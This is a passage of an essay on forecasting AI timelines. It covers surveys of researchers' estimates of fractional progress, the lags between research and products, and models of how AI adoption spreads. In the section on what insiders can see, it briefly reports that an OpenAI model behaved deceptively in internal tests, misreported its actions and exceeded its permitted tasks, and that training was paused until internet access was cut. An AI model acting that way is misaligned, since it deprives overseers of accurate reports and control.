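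Hanson doubts that people can estimate such distances. In The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* he writes that impressive demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, that he was once wrong about them himself, and that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". His own median date for human-level AI is roughly 2150. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a related argument. Nobody has a good sense of how much research remains, so if progress does not come in large jumps, people should think the field is more likely to be halfway than five years from the end, because the last five years are a small part of the whole. This is a reason to distrust very short timelines, but it also undermines his survey, because respondents can't say that a field has covered 10% of the distance without knowing roughly how long the distance is. It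 helps that his question asks about a subfield they know and two decades they lived through, but they still have to guess how much research remains.

### Veterans and newcomers

AI Impacts included almost the same question in its 2016 survey, without requiring twenty years' experience. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area and how far it had progressed in that time, as a fraction of the distance from its level when they started to roughly human-level ability. To estimate the years remaining from 2020, AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* divides each person's years in the area by that fraction, then subtracts the years already worked and another four. AI Impacts left out the four people who said their area was already at or beyond human level.

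| Group | Number of people | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |

The longer people had worked in an area, the later the implied date. AI Impacts suggests two explanations. If most of the progress was recent, people with long careers are averaging the fast years with many slow ones. Alternatively, newcomers may overestimate the significance of the progress they have seen.

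Acceleration alone would produce this kind of gap, even if everyone judged correctly. In the worked example with a ten-year doubling, the veteran of twenty years reports 10%, while a colleague with equally good judgment who joined five years ago reports about 4%. Extrapolated at a constant rate, the veteran's answer gives 180 years and the newcomer's about 115, but the true figure is 30. The newcomer is closer because the last five years reflect the current speed better than the last twenty do, but both estimates are far too long.

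There is a limit to how much of the gap acceleration can explain. A veteran has seen all the progress a newcomer has seen, plus whatever came before. If both agree on how far the field still has to go, the ratio of their extrapolated waiting times can be at most the ratio of their career lengths, and it reaches that limit only if no progress happened before the newcomer arrived. Counted from 2016, the medians for the most and least experienced groups are about 146 and 28 years, a ratio of roughly five. Acceleration could account for the whole gap only if the veterans' careers were at least five times as long and nearly all the progress happened during the newcomers' careers. That is possible, but more probably the groups also disagreed about how far the field had to go, or worked in different subfields. Chance may also have played a large part, since the most experienced group had only eight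 people.

Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023 and got a median of 19 years. Their appendix says they divided years worked by the fraction covered, which gives the total time from the start of a career. If they made no further adjustment, the time remaining is shorter than 19 years, by about five years for most people. They regard the figure as a very rough check on the 24 years that respondents gave when asked about HLMI directly. They expect the 19-year estimate to be too late because it assumes a constant rate of progress, and most respondents had reported acceleration.

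### What can distort these judgments

Short careers are the most obvious problem. Someone with six years in a field is comparing one three-year period with the next, and a single discovery can decide the result. A longer period does not always help, because the result can still depend on the starting date. Hanson saw no clear acceleration in his field over twenty years, but thought one could fairly say it had slowed over thirty, because the longer period included a major advance, Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning.

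A boom also attracts students and funding, so while it lasts, many people in the field have only ever seen it do well. Researchers whose topics stall may move to other topics or leave, and a survey of people who published at leading conferences in the previous year will then miss them. The 2016 survey covered only machine learning researchers, just as machine learning was overtaking other approaches. AI Impacts points out that it left out analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, two of the slow subfields in Hanson's survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a related bias, that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

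Hanson tried to prevent part of this by asking people to judge their field as they would have defined it twenty years earlier, because they might otherwise define it by whatever had succeeded. For example, a language researcher in 2023 who thinks of the field as building chatbots will remember enormous progress but may overlook the aims of 2003 that nobody achieved. The rule is hard to follow when a general method has made the old aims obsolete, because the researcher then has to decide whether bypassing a problem counts as progress.

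Memory may favour recent events. A result from last year is easier to recall in detail than one from a decade ago, and old advances seem obvious once everybody relies on them. Researchers also notice more as they gain experience. A first-year doctoral student misses much of what is going on, and may later mistake their own improved understanding for faster progress in the field. The surveys do not compare people's answers with a record of what happened in their areas, so the size of these effects is unknown. They cannot be overwhelming, because between 10% and 18% of respondents remembered the first half as faster, and several of Hanson's veterans saw no speed-up or a slowdown.

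The units for measuring progress are also unclear. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video. There is no obvious way to convert these scores into a fraction of the way to human ability, because the last few percent of errors may take longer to remove than all the others, or one new method may remove most of them at once. Peter Norvig, then at Google, told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. That could be most of the progress needed for a useful product but only a small part of the progress needed to match a human translator.

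The 2016 answers show a similar confusion about what is being measured. Some people gave their area as "machine learning" or "deep learning" as a whole, and others gave a narrow one, such as robotics. If machine learning as a whole reaches human level only when its parts do, it should get there no sooner than the typical part. Yet the broad answers implied that human level was 32 years away from 2020, and the narrow ones implied 44. The two groups may have understood "roughly human level abilities" differently.

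Converting subfield estimates into a date for HLMI requires an assumption about how to combine them, even if every estimate is perfect. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. But HLMI requires machines to do every task, which suggests that its date depends on the slowest subfield that matters. Thore Husfeldt told Hanson that work on explanations people can understand had covered less than 0.5% of the distance in twenty years. At a constant rate, the rest would take nearly 4,000 years. But Grace and colleagues note that many areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and that a few very successful methods could automate everything while the others remained far from human level. Language models did something like this in several branches of language research, so HLMI may not depend on progress within the slowest subfield.

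### Does seniority change the forecast date?

The surveys don't show veterans forecasting HLMI later than newcomers, even though veterans' estimates of progress imply much later dates. In 2016 neither seniority, measured in years since the start of a doctorate, nor citation count predicted a person's HLMI date. For seniority the p-value was 0.47, so if there were no relationship, one at least as strong as the one observed would still appear by chance about half the time. But the regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* does not rule out a moderate effect. It estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in seniority lengthens the forecast by about 10%, with a 95% interval from about 15% shorter to about 40% longer.

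The 2023 survey also found no significant difference in forecast HLMI dates by time in the field or citations. Grace and colleagues compared four groups of 36 to 65 people by time in the field, and four groups of similar size by citations. Individual forecasts vary so widely that comparing groups this small could easily miss a difference of several years.

Senior researchers were also less likely to answer. In 2016, respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. This creates little bias in the published dates if seniority hardly affects timelines. It matters more for the career question, because the answer depends partly on the length of the respondent's career.

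Two things could explain why seniority affects the extrapolations but apparently not the forecasts. Researchers may be allowing for acceleration in their forecasts. In the worked example, the veteran and the newcomer would both arrive at 30 years if they knew the doubling time and used it. Or researchers may be repeating a figure common among their colleagues or in the press, rather than basing their dates on their own experience.

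The regional differences fit the second explanation better. In 2016, the combined forecast for respondents with a first degree from Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years. For those with a first degree from North America, it was 74 years. Many of the Asian-educated respondents were by then working elsewhere, and all of the respondents published at the same two conferences, so the two groups are unlikely to have seen the field move at such different speeds. In 2023, the Asian-educated group still expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

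In a table published by AI Impacts, 57.8% of all respondents in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would have "extremely bad" results, such as human extinction. The figure was 54.4% for those with at least five years in their field, 51.4% for those with at least ten and 48.0% for those with at least twenty. AI Impacts describes these differences as small. They suggest that long-serving researchers are somewhat less worried about catastrophe. The table does not cover when respondents expect HLMI, so it cannot show whether seniority affects timelines.

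## How long AI techniques take to become products

Practitioners also see how quickly research in their field turns into products. If a technique appeared in a conference paper in 2020 and in a product in 2022, they may expect the techniques in this year's papers to reach customers just as quickly. That expectation matters more for forecasts of transformative change than for forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because people can't use a technique widely until somebody builds it into a product.

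### Choosing the two dates

Choosing start and end dates for the lag between research and product takes some judgement. The lag could start with the paper that introduced the idea, a later paper that made it work well, or a prototype. It could end when the first customer pays for a trial version, when a company builds the technique into its standard product, or when anyone can buy it.

There are several reasonable ways to measure how long it took for learning from human feedback, a method that helped teach chatbots to follow instructions, to become a product. In this method, people compare pairs of a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the system is trained further to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in June 2017, testing it on Atari games and simulated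 robots. OpenAI researchers applied it to a language model in September 2019. In January 2022 OpenAI made a family of models called InstructGPT the default for developers who paid for its service, and it launched ChatGPT that November. The lag is two years and four months from the 2019 paper to InstructGPT, or five years and five months from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT.

Even the January 2022 date is open to dispute. OpenAI later disclosed that the models it was selling then had been trained on outputs that people had rated highly, but without the reinforcement-learning step described in the research papers. If only the full method counts, the date moves to November 2022.

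The choice of end point usually matters less when a company releases a single new model. For example, OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days" (*GPT-6 Astra*).

### Measurements from other industries

Economists were measuring the lag between research and products long before the AI boom. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed the research executives of 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries. He asked which of the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have been delayed by at least a year without academic research from the previous 15 years. About 11% of the products and 9% of the processes met this test. For these innovations, an average of seven years passed between the academic finding and the first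 commercial introduction. If an innovation needed several findings, Mansfield counted from the last one.

The average was 4.2 years for instruments, 9.8 for metals and 7.0 for information processing, the industry closest to AI. Larger firms were slower, by about four and a half months for each extra billion dollars of annual sales.

Mansfield's figures exclude the slowest cases because they count only innovations that used research from the previous 15 years. Some people in the drug industry told him this window was too short. He was somewhat reassured by an earlier dataset for 1953–73, which had no such limit and gave an average lag of 7.2 years, although the two datasets differed in other ways too. Mansfield (1998), an update also titled *Academic research and industrial innovation*, used data from 77 firms for 1986–94 and found a significantly shorter lag, so the lag was already falling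 before the web became a business.

*Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (Adams, 1990) reports a much longer lag. Adams tested how well measures of accumulated academic science explained productivity in manufacturing industries. Research took roughly 20 years from its appearance in the academic community to affect the productivity of the industry that absorbed it. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology and about 30 for science that reached an industry through other industries. Adams's 20 years and Mansfield's seven are compatible because a first sale does almost nothing for an industry's productivity. However, the two studies cover different research, so the 13-year difference does not measure the time for adoption.

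*The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) relied on citations instead of executives' memories. It linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research articles and counted the steps between them. An article that a patent cites directly is one step away, and an article cited only by that article is two steps away. Of the articles cited at least once, 80% connected to a patent through some chain of citations, usually two to four steps long. The method usefully includes papers that never led directly to anything, because it starts with research as well as with inventions. But the 80% can't be read as a success rate, because a patent three citations away may owe the original paper very little, and many patents never become products.

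### The dates for AI

The paper that introduced the transformer, by Google researchers, appeared online on 12 June 2017, the same day as the human-feedback paper. In October 2018 Google published BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. A year later, Google was using BERT on about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. OpenAI also built its GPT models on the transformer.

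Diffusion models took longer. These models learn to remove noise from images a little at a time, so they can turn pure noise into a new picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the idea in March 2015, but other methods made better pictures for years. Jonathan Ho and colleagues used diffusion to produce high-quality images in June 2020. OpenAI started selling pictures from DALL-E 2, which uses the technique, in July 2022.

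Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Eric Zelikman and colleagues published a similar method in March 2022, in which a language model learned from its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 but did not explain in detail how it had trained it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training method in January 2025.

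| Technique and product | Early start | Late start | Product | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer in Google Search | June 2017 | October 2018 (BERT) | October 2019 | 2 years 4 months, or 1 year |
| Transformer in ChatGPT | June 2017 | May 2020 (GPT-3) | November 2022 | 5 years 5 months, or 2 years 6 months |
| Human feedback in InstructGPT | June 2017 | September 2019 | January 2022 | 4 years 7 months, or 2 years 4 months |
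| Diffusion in DALL-E 2 | March 2015 | June 2020 | July 2022 | 7 years 4 months, or 2 years 1 month |
| Reinforcement learning in o1-preview | March 2022 | January 2025 | September 2024 | about 2 years 6 months, or minus 4 months |

Mansfield measured from the last finding an innovation needed, so his figures are best compared with the later starting points. Without o1-preview, the average lag from those points is about two years, compared with his seven for information processing. Part of the difference is probably real, because software needs no factory, Google and OpenAI were selling the results of their own research, and Google already had the customers. But these five are famous successes picked with hindsight, while Mansfield asked each firm about everything it had introduced in a decade.

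Frequent releases are also easy to confuse with a short lag. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, 75 days after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. That interval doesn't show how old the techniques in the new model were, because a company could release an improved model every week using ideas from ten years earlier.

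### Self-driving cars and radiologists

Impressive prototypes of self-driving cars appeared long before the cars had customers. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In 2007 six finished a course where they had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Google started its own project in 2009, and in September 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the cars within five years.

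Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began carrying selected residents of Phoenix in April 2017 with an employee behind the wheel. It launched a paid service in December 2018 and opened rides without a human driver to the general public there in October 2020. These dates came about nine and a half, eleven and thirteen years after the 2007 race. Brin's forecast was just met if the first date counts, but missed by three years if the last one does. Waymo reported about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas in early 2026, so the product now exists. However, its cars work only in areas that the company has prepared for, and nobody yet sells a car that can drive itself wherever a person could.

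One reason for the delay is that a self-driving car's passenger can't spot a mistake and try again, as a chatbot's user often can. Another is that evidence of safety takes a long time to collect. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how much driving is needed, using the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars had the same death rate *r*, the chance of *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*, or 275 million miles. A developer would therefore have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years. Developers can also use simulations and count less serious crashes, which are more common,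 but someone still has to decide that this evidence is enough.

Radiology is a different kind of slow case, because the products came quickly. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Two months later, a little over four years after deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a deep-learning product from Arterys for analysing heart scans. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology.

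The ten years have passed, and hospitals still want radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Most of the authorised products look for one or a few conditions on one type of scan. A radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, compares it with earlier ones and discusses the result with other doctors. Products that read images arrived quickly, but that did not justify Hinton's move from a forecast about a task to advice about an occupation. He had led the group behind the 2012 breakthrough and knew the research unusually well, so ignorance of the technique is unlikely to explain his mistake.

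### The techniques that never arrived

Lists of AI products leave out techniques that have not become products, so they make the typical wait look too short. Suppose researchers publish ten techniques in the same year. Three reach products after 2, 3 and 5 years, and the other seven still have not after ten years. The average wait calculated from a list of products would be (2 + 3 + 5) ÷ 3, or about 3.3 years. The median for all ten techniques is more than ten years, because more than half have not reached products. The mean is still unknown, but it must be at least 8 years, because seven of the waits have already lasted ten years.

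Judging how quickly AI research becomes products by looking only at the successes is an example of survivorship bias. In October 2017, Hinton and two colleagues published a paper on capsule networks, a proposed replacement for the standard way of recognising images. The paper attracted a great deal of attention, but no well-known product uses capsules. The transformer paper had come out four months earlier, and a search engine was using transformers just over two years after its publication. A practitioner who remembers 2017 only for the transformer may therefore overestimate how quickly the field's ideas usually reach products.

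Including recent papers causes a similar error, even if every technique eventually becomes a product. If half of all techniques take two years to reach a product and half take eight, someone who looks in 2026 at techniques published since 2019 will find only products that took two years, because none of the slow ones can have arrived yet. The average will seem to be two years when it is five. The error is larger in a field that has grown fast, as AI has, because more of its papers are recent. It would be fairer to list the prominent papers of, say, 2015 and follow every one forward, including those since forgotten.

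The quick cases matter despite survivorship bias, because a few techniques may account for most of AI's effect on an economy. The transformer alone is in nearly every major language product. Forecasters of transformative change need to know how soon the most important techniques reach products, and the typical paper's lag is of little use for that. But nobody knows in advance which papers will introduce those techniques, and the table of successes can't be used to predict how long a technique that is still missing will take.

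### What insiders can see

The dates of papers and products were a better guide to how long techniques take to become products when companies published their research before selling it. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. When a product comes out before any paper about it, as o1-preview did before DeepSeek published its recipe, the measured lag is negative. But Reuters had reported on the project behind o1-preview, then called Q*, in November 2023, ten months before the release. Outsiders who date research by its publication will therefore think companies turn ideas into products faster than they do.

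Products can also make research look slower than it is, because companies hold back some of their models. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for October because, in internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to customers seven weeks after the cancellation, but never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so a count of products would miss it.

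OpenAI treats use by its own staff separately from release, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. According to Rojas, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first externally deployed model that OpenAI rated "High" for AI self-improvement, a category covering the ability to speed up AI research. This does not rule out an earlier internal model with the same rating.

OpenAI has withheld another model for longer. On 8 September, it announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had settled a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on his work on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). On 6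 October, OpenAI published hundreds more results from the same model and wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model responsibly. The model was still not public at the end of November.

By then OpenAI's staff had had the model for at least three months. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account, which says its researchers had noticed a "step change in performance" by 1 September. Meanwhile OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented GPT-6.2 Astra to customers as its "new frontier model". Astra may well be better than the internal model at office work, but outsiders have no way to compare them.

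Outsiders also have trouble judging the results they are shown. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems but did not disclose its prompts. About 42% of the main results came with proofs that a computer can check, according to Infobae, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within two days after experts found a significant error. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he told Scientific American that claims about the model solving problems in a single attempt should count as unverified until other people can use the model.

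Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the model made progress on at most about one in six of the problems it tried. OpenAI's staff can see from the failures whether the model nearly succeeded or got nowhere, but outsiders mostly read the successes, which is another case of survivorship bias.

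Even when an AI product's launch draws wide attention, the company's staff can already have a better model. OpenAI says it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training finished, and it released the model in March 2023, so training must have ended by mid-September 2022. When ChatGPT launched that November, it ran on an older model, though OpenAI staff already had GPT-4.

But insiders don't always see results coming. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold that year below 20%, under slightly stricter rules. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Noam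 Brown said the result had surprised people inside the company too. Insiders also lack inside knowledge of other companies' work. OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems.

The time competitors take to match a released model gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a delay of about a year. Both estimates rest on benchmarks, and developers who prepare for the benchmarks can make the delay look shorter. Both also cover only released models, because people outside a company can't test the models it hasn't released. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it,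 and open-weight developers need another three months to match it, someone who can study only open-weight models is nine months behind that company's staff.

A nine-month lead helps with forecasting next year's products or benchmark scores, but it can't by itself explain why forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differ by several decades. An engineer with an unreleased model knows roughly what customers will soon be able to buy, but still has to guess how much research remains before HLMI. If the model does something the engineer had thought was twenty years away, the engineer has a good reason to expect HLMI sooner. Outsiders can't yet check that reason, so they can't tell whether the engineer has strong evidence or is just excited by an impressive demonstration.

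## How available products spread, and why experts disagree about the delay

Anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT from the day it launched in November 2022. Yet in July 2026 only 22% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI of any kind in the previous two weeks. Much of the disagreement about when AI will transform society is about how long AI will take to spread.

### Why adoption follows an S-curve

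Much of diffusion theory comes from studies of how farmers adopted hybrid corn, which yielded more than ordinary corn but required new seed every year. In 1941 the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 Iowa farmers about it. All but two had adopted it since 1928, usually after trying it on a small plot. Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) extended this kind of research to innovations in general.

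Rogers grouped people by when they adopt a new technology. He assumed adoption dates form a bell curve, and divided the curve at the average date and at whole standard deviations from that date. The first 2.5% of adopters are "innovators", the next 13.5% "early adopters", the next 34% the "early majority", another 34% the "late majority" and the last 16% "laggards". The total number of adopters rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, forming an S-curve. Because the percentages follow from where Rogers divided the curve, they are the same for every technology and cannot show how long the majority will take to adopt one. But the categories do suggest one way AI practitioners could misjudge the pace of adoption, since most of their friends and colleagues probably belong to the first 16%.

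In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied why some places adopt new technology sooner and faster than others by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to the share of each state's corn land planted with hybrids. The curve is *K*/(1 + e^(−(*a*+*bt*))), where *K* is the ceiling, *b* is the speed, *t* is the time in years, and *a* sets how early the rise begins. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/*b* years. Iowa's *b* was about 1, so its farmers needed just over four years. Alabama's was about half that, and its farmers also began more than a decade later.

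Griliches explained both differences mainly by profit. Hybridisation was a breeding method, and each region needed seed bred for its own soil and climate. Seed companies first developed seed for the regions where they could sell the most, and farmers switched faster where the extra yield was worth more. General AI models may be similar if hospitals and law firms can't do much with them until somebody adapts them to their work.

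In 1969 Frank Bass published an equation for the spread of new products:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here t is the time since launch in years, F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, and dF/dt is the rate at which that share grows. The coefficient p is the yearly rate at which people adopt regardless of what others do, and q measures how much the adoption rate rises as others adopt. The last factor, 1 − F, is the share who have not yet adopted.

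Researchers often use p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which are averages from a 1990 review of earlier applications of the model. At launch, 3% of eventual adopters are joining per year. When half have joined, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.22, so 11% of all eventual adopters are joining per year. Solving the equation for F = ½ gives

t = ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q) = ln(14.67)/0.41 ≈ 6.5 years.

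With these values, F is about 4% after one year, 15% after three, 33% after five and 81% after ten. If p were a tenth as large, because hardly anyone would try the product before seeing others use it, F would take almost 13 years to reach 50%.

F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product, and early on nobody knows how many eventual adopters there will be. If 15% of firms have a product after three years, F is 15% if every firm will eventually adopt it, but 50% if only 30% of firms ever will.

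### Decades between use and productivity

Even after people start using a technology, it may take a long time to make them more productive. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, reported that electric motors provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share did not reach half until around 1920.

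In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. The layout of the building depended on the shafts, and a repair could stop a whole floor. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came once every machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run only those they needed. This required new buildings and different jobs, and an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to hurry. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, and David's estimates linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of these smaller motors.

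*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes a related pattern. Suppose a firm's 100 workers each make one unit a day, and the firm moves ten of them from production to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians do not count the redesign as output even though it is valuable. If the redesign later raises output to 115 units with all 100 back at work, measured productivity ends up 15% above where it began. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are making such investments and overstate it later, when the investments raise output but are not counted as an input. After adjusting for investments of this kind related to computer hardware and software, the three economists estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above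 the official level.

The J-curve makes it hard to learn much from weak productivity figures, because a technology with delayed benefits can look the same for years as one with none. The economist Paul Krugman agrees that the example of electrification helped economists anticipate the delayed gains from information technology (IT). But he would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which had no radical new technology behind it, and to the IT boom, which ended disappointingly early. If he is right, a long delay does not mean that a large gain is coming.

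### How widely people and firms use AI

The usual adoption figures count very different things.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | more than 900 million (February 2026) | People who used it at least once in a week, by OpenAI's count |
| American firms using AI | 22% (July 2026) | Firms with employees that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks |
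| The same, weighted by employment | 32% (around the end of 2025) | Share of employment at firms that use AI, whether or not each worker does |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | about 41% (November 2025) | People who report such use, however brief |
| Large companies scaling AI agents | 40% (mid-2026) | Survey respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue |
| Companies with higher profits from AI | 37% (mid-2026) | Survey respondents who credit AI with any contribution at all |

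OpenAI's figure is the most impressive, and it was 200 million as recently as August 2024. However, a person who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts the same as one who works with it all day.

The Census Bureau's percentage is lower partly because most firms are small, and small firms are less likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. By August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Employees may also use AI without their firm reporting it, which would help explain why *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that 41% of individuals used generative AI for work when only 18% of firms reported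 using any AI.

The Census series is easy to misread because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Only around 9% of firms said yes to the old question in mid-2025, so much of the apparent doubling by the end of the year came from the new wording. Poleg therefore charts the two versions separately. Allen calculates that the share rose by 68% under the old question in the year to September 2025. Under the new question, it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, which is equivalent to about 35% a year. Growth may have slowed, or the broader question may have started from a higher base.

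Newer figures are consistent with a steady rise. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17–20% from mid-December to early May. Firms have also become better at predicting their own use. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compared firms' expected and actual use. In late 2023, the share of firms using AI grew about half as much over six months as firms had expected. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were using it six months later.

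Evidence on profits comes mostly from large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. That is four times the Census share, which suggests the two samples are very different. At companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling up agents (AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of work by themselves), up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

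The share who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit stayed at 37%, even though 80% of those who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. About 6% of respondents credited it with at least 5% of profit and called its effect significant. Tinkoff and colleagues found that this group was more likely to redesign its work around AI than to add AI to existing routines, much as the factory owners of the 1920s eventually did. McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, and profitable companies may be able to afford more of them. People may also overestimate their own productivity.

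In 2025, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only about half that share reported a reduction, while the share predicting cuts for the following year rose to 39%.

### When will half of firms use AI?

A forecast from the Census series depends on the curve used to extend it. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22%, or half a percentage point a month. If growth continues in a straight line, the remaining 28 points to reach 50% will take 56 months, until March 2031.

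If adoption instead follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds of using AI, meaning users divided by non-users, grow at a constant rate. The odds rose 28% in eight months, from 18/82 to 22/78. At that rate, they would reach 1, with half of firms using AI, after another 40 months.

| Curve | Half of firms use AI in |
|---|---|
| Straight line | March 2031 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | November 2029 |
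| Logistic, ceiling 80% | March 2030 |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | April 2031 |
| Logistic, ceiling below 50% | never |

So the choice between a straight line and the usual S-curve moves the date by 16 months. Rounding matters even more, because a reported 18% could be anything from 17.5% to 18.5%, and 22% has the same margin. That alone could put the straight line's date anywhere from March 2030 to November 2032, and sampling error would widen the range further. Eight months of data can rule out very little about the next five years. Whatever the date, the firms counted as users will include those that use AI only to draft advertisements.

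### The case that diffusion sets the pace

The best-known case for a long delay is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

They distinguish four stages: the invention of methods, the development of products, adoption by individual users, and the changes to organisations and laws that let people make full use of a technology. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure. Benchmarks measure only the methods, while surveys measure adoption and economic indicators measure the last stage. Since AI has most of its effects when people use it, fast progress in the first stage brings transformation quickly only if the other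 three can keep up. The essay gives several reasons to think they can't keep up.

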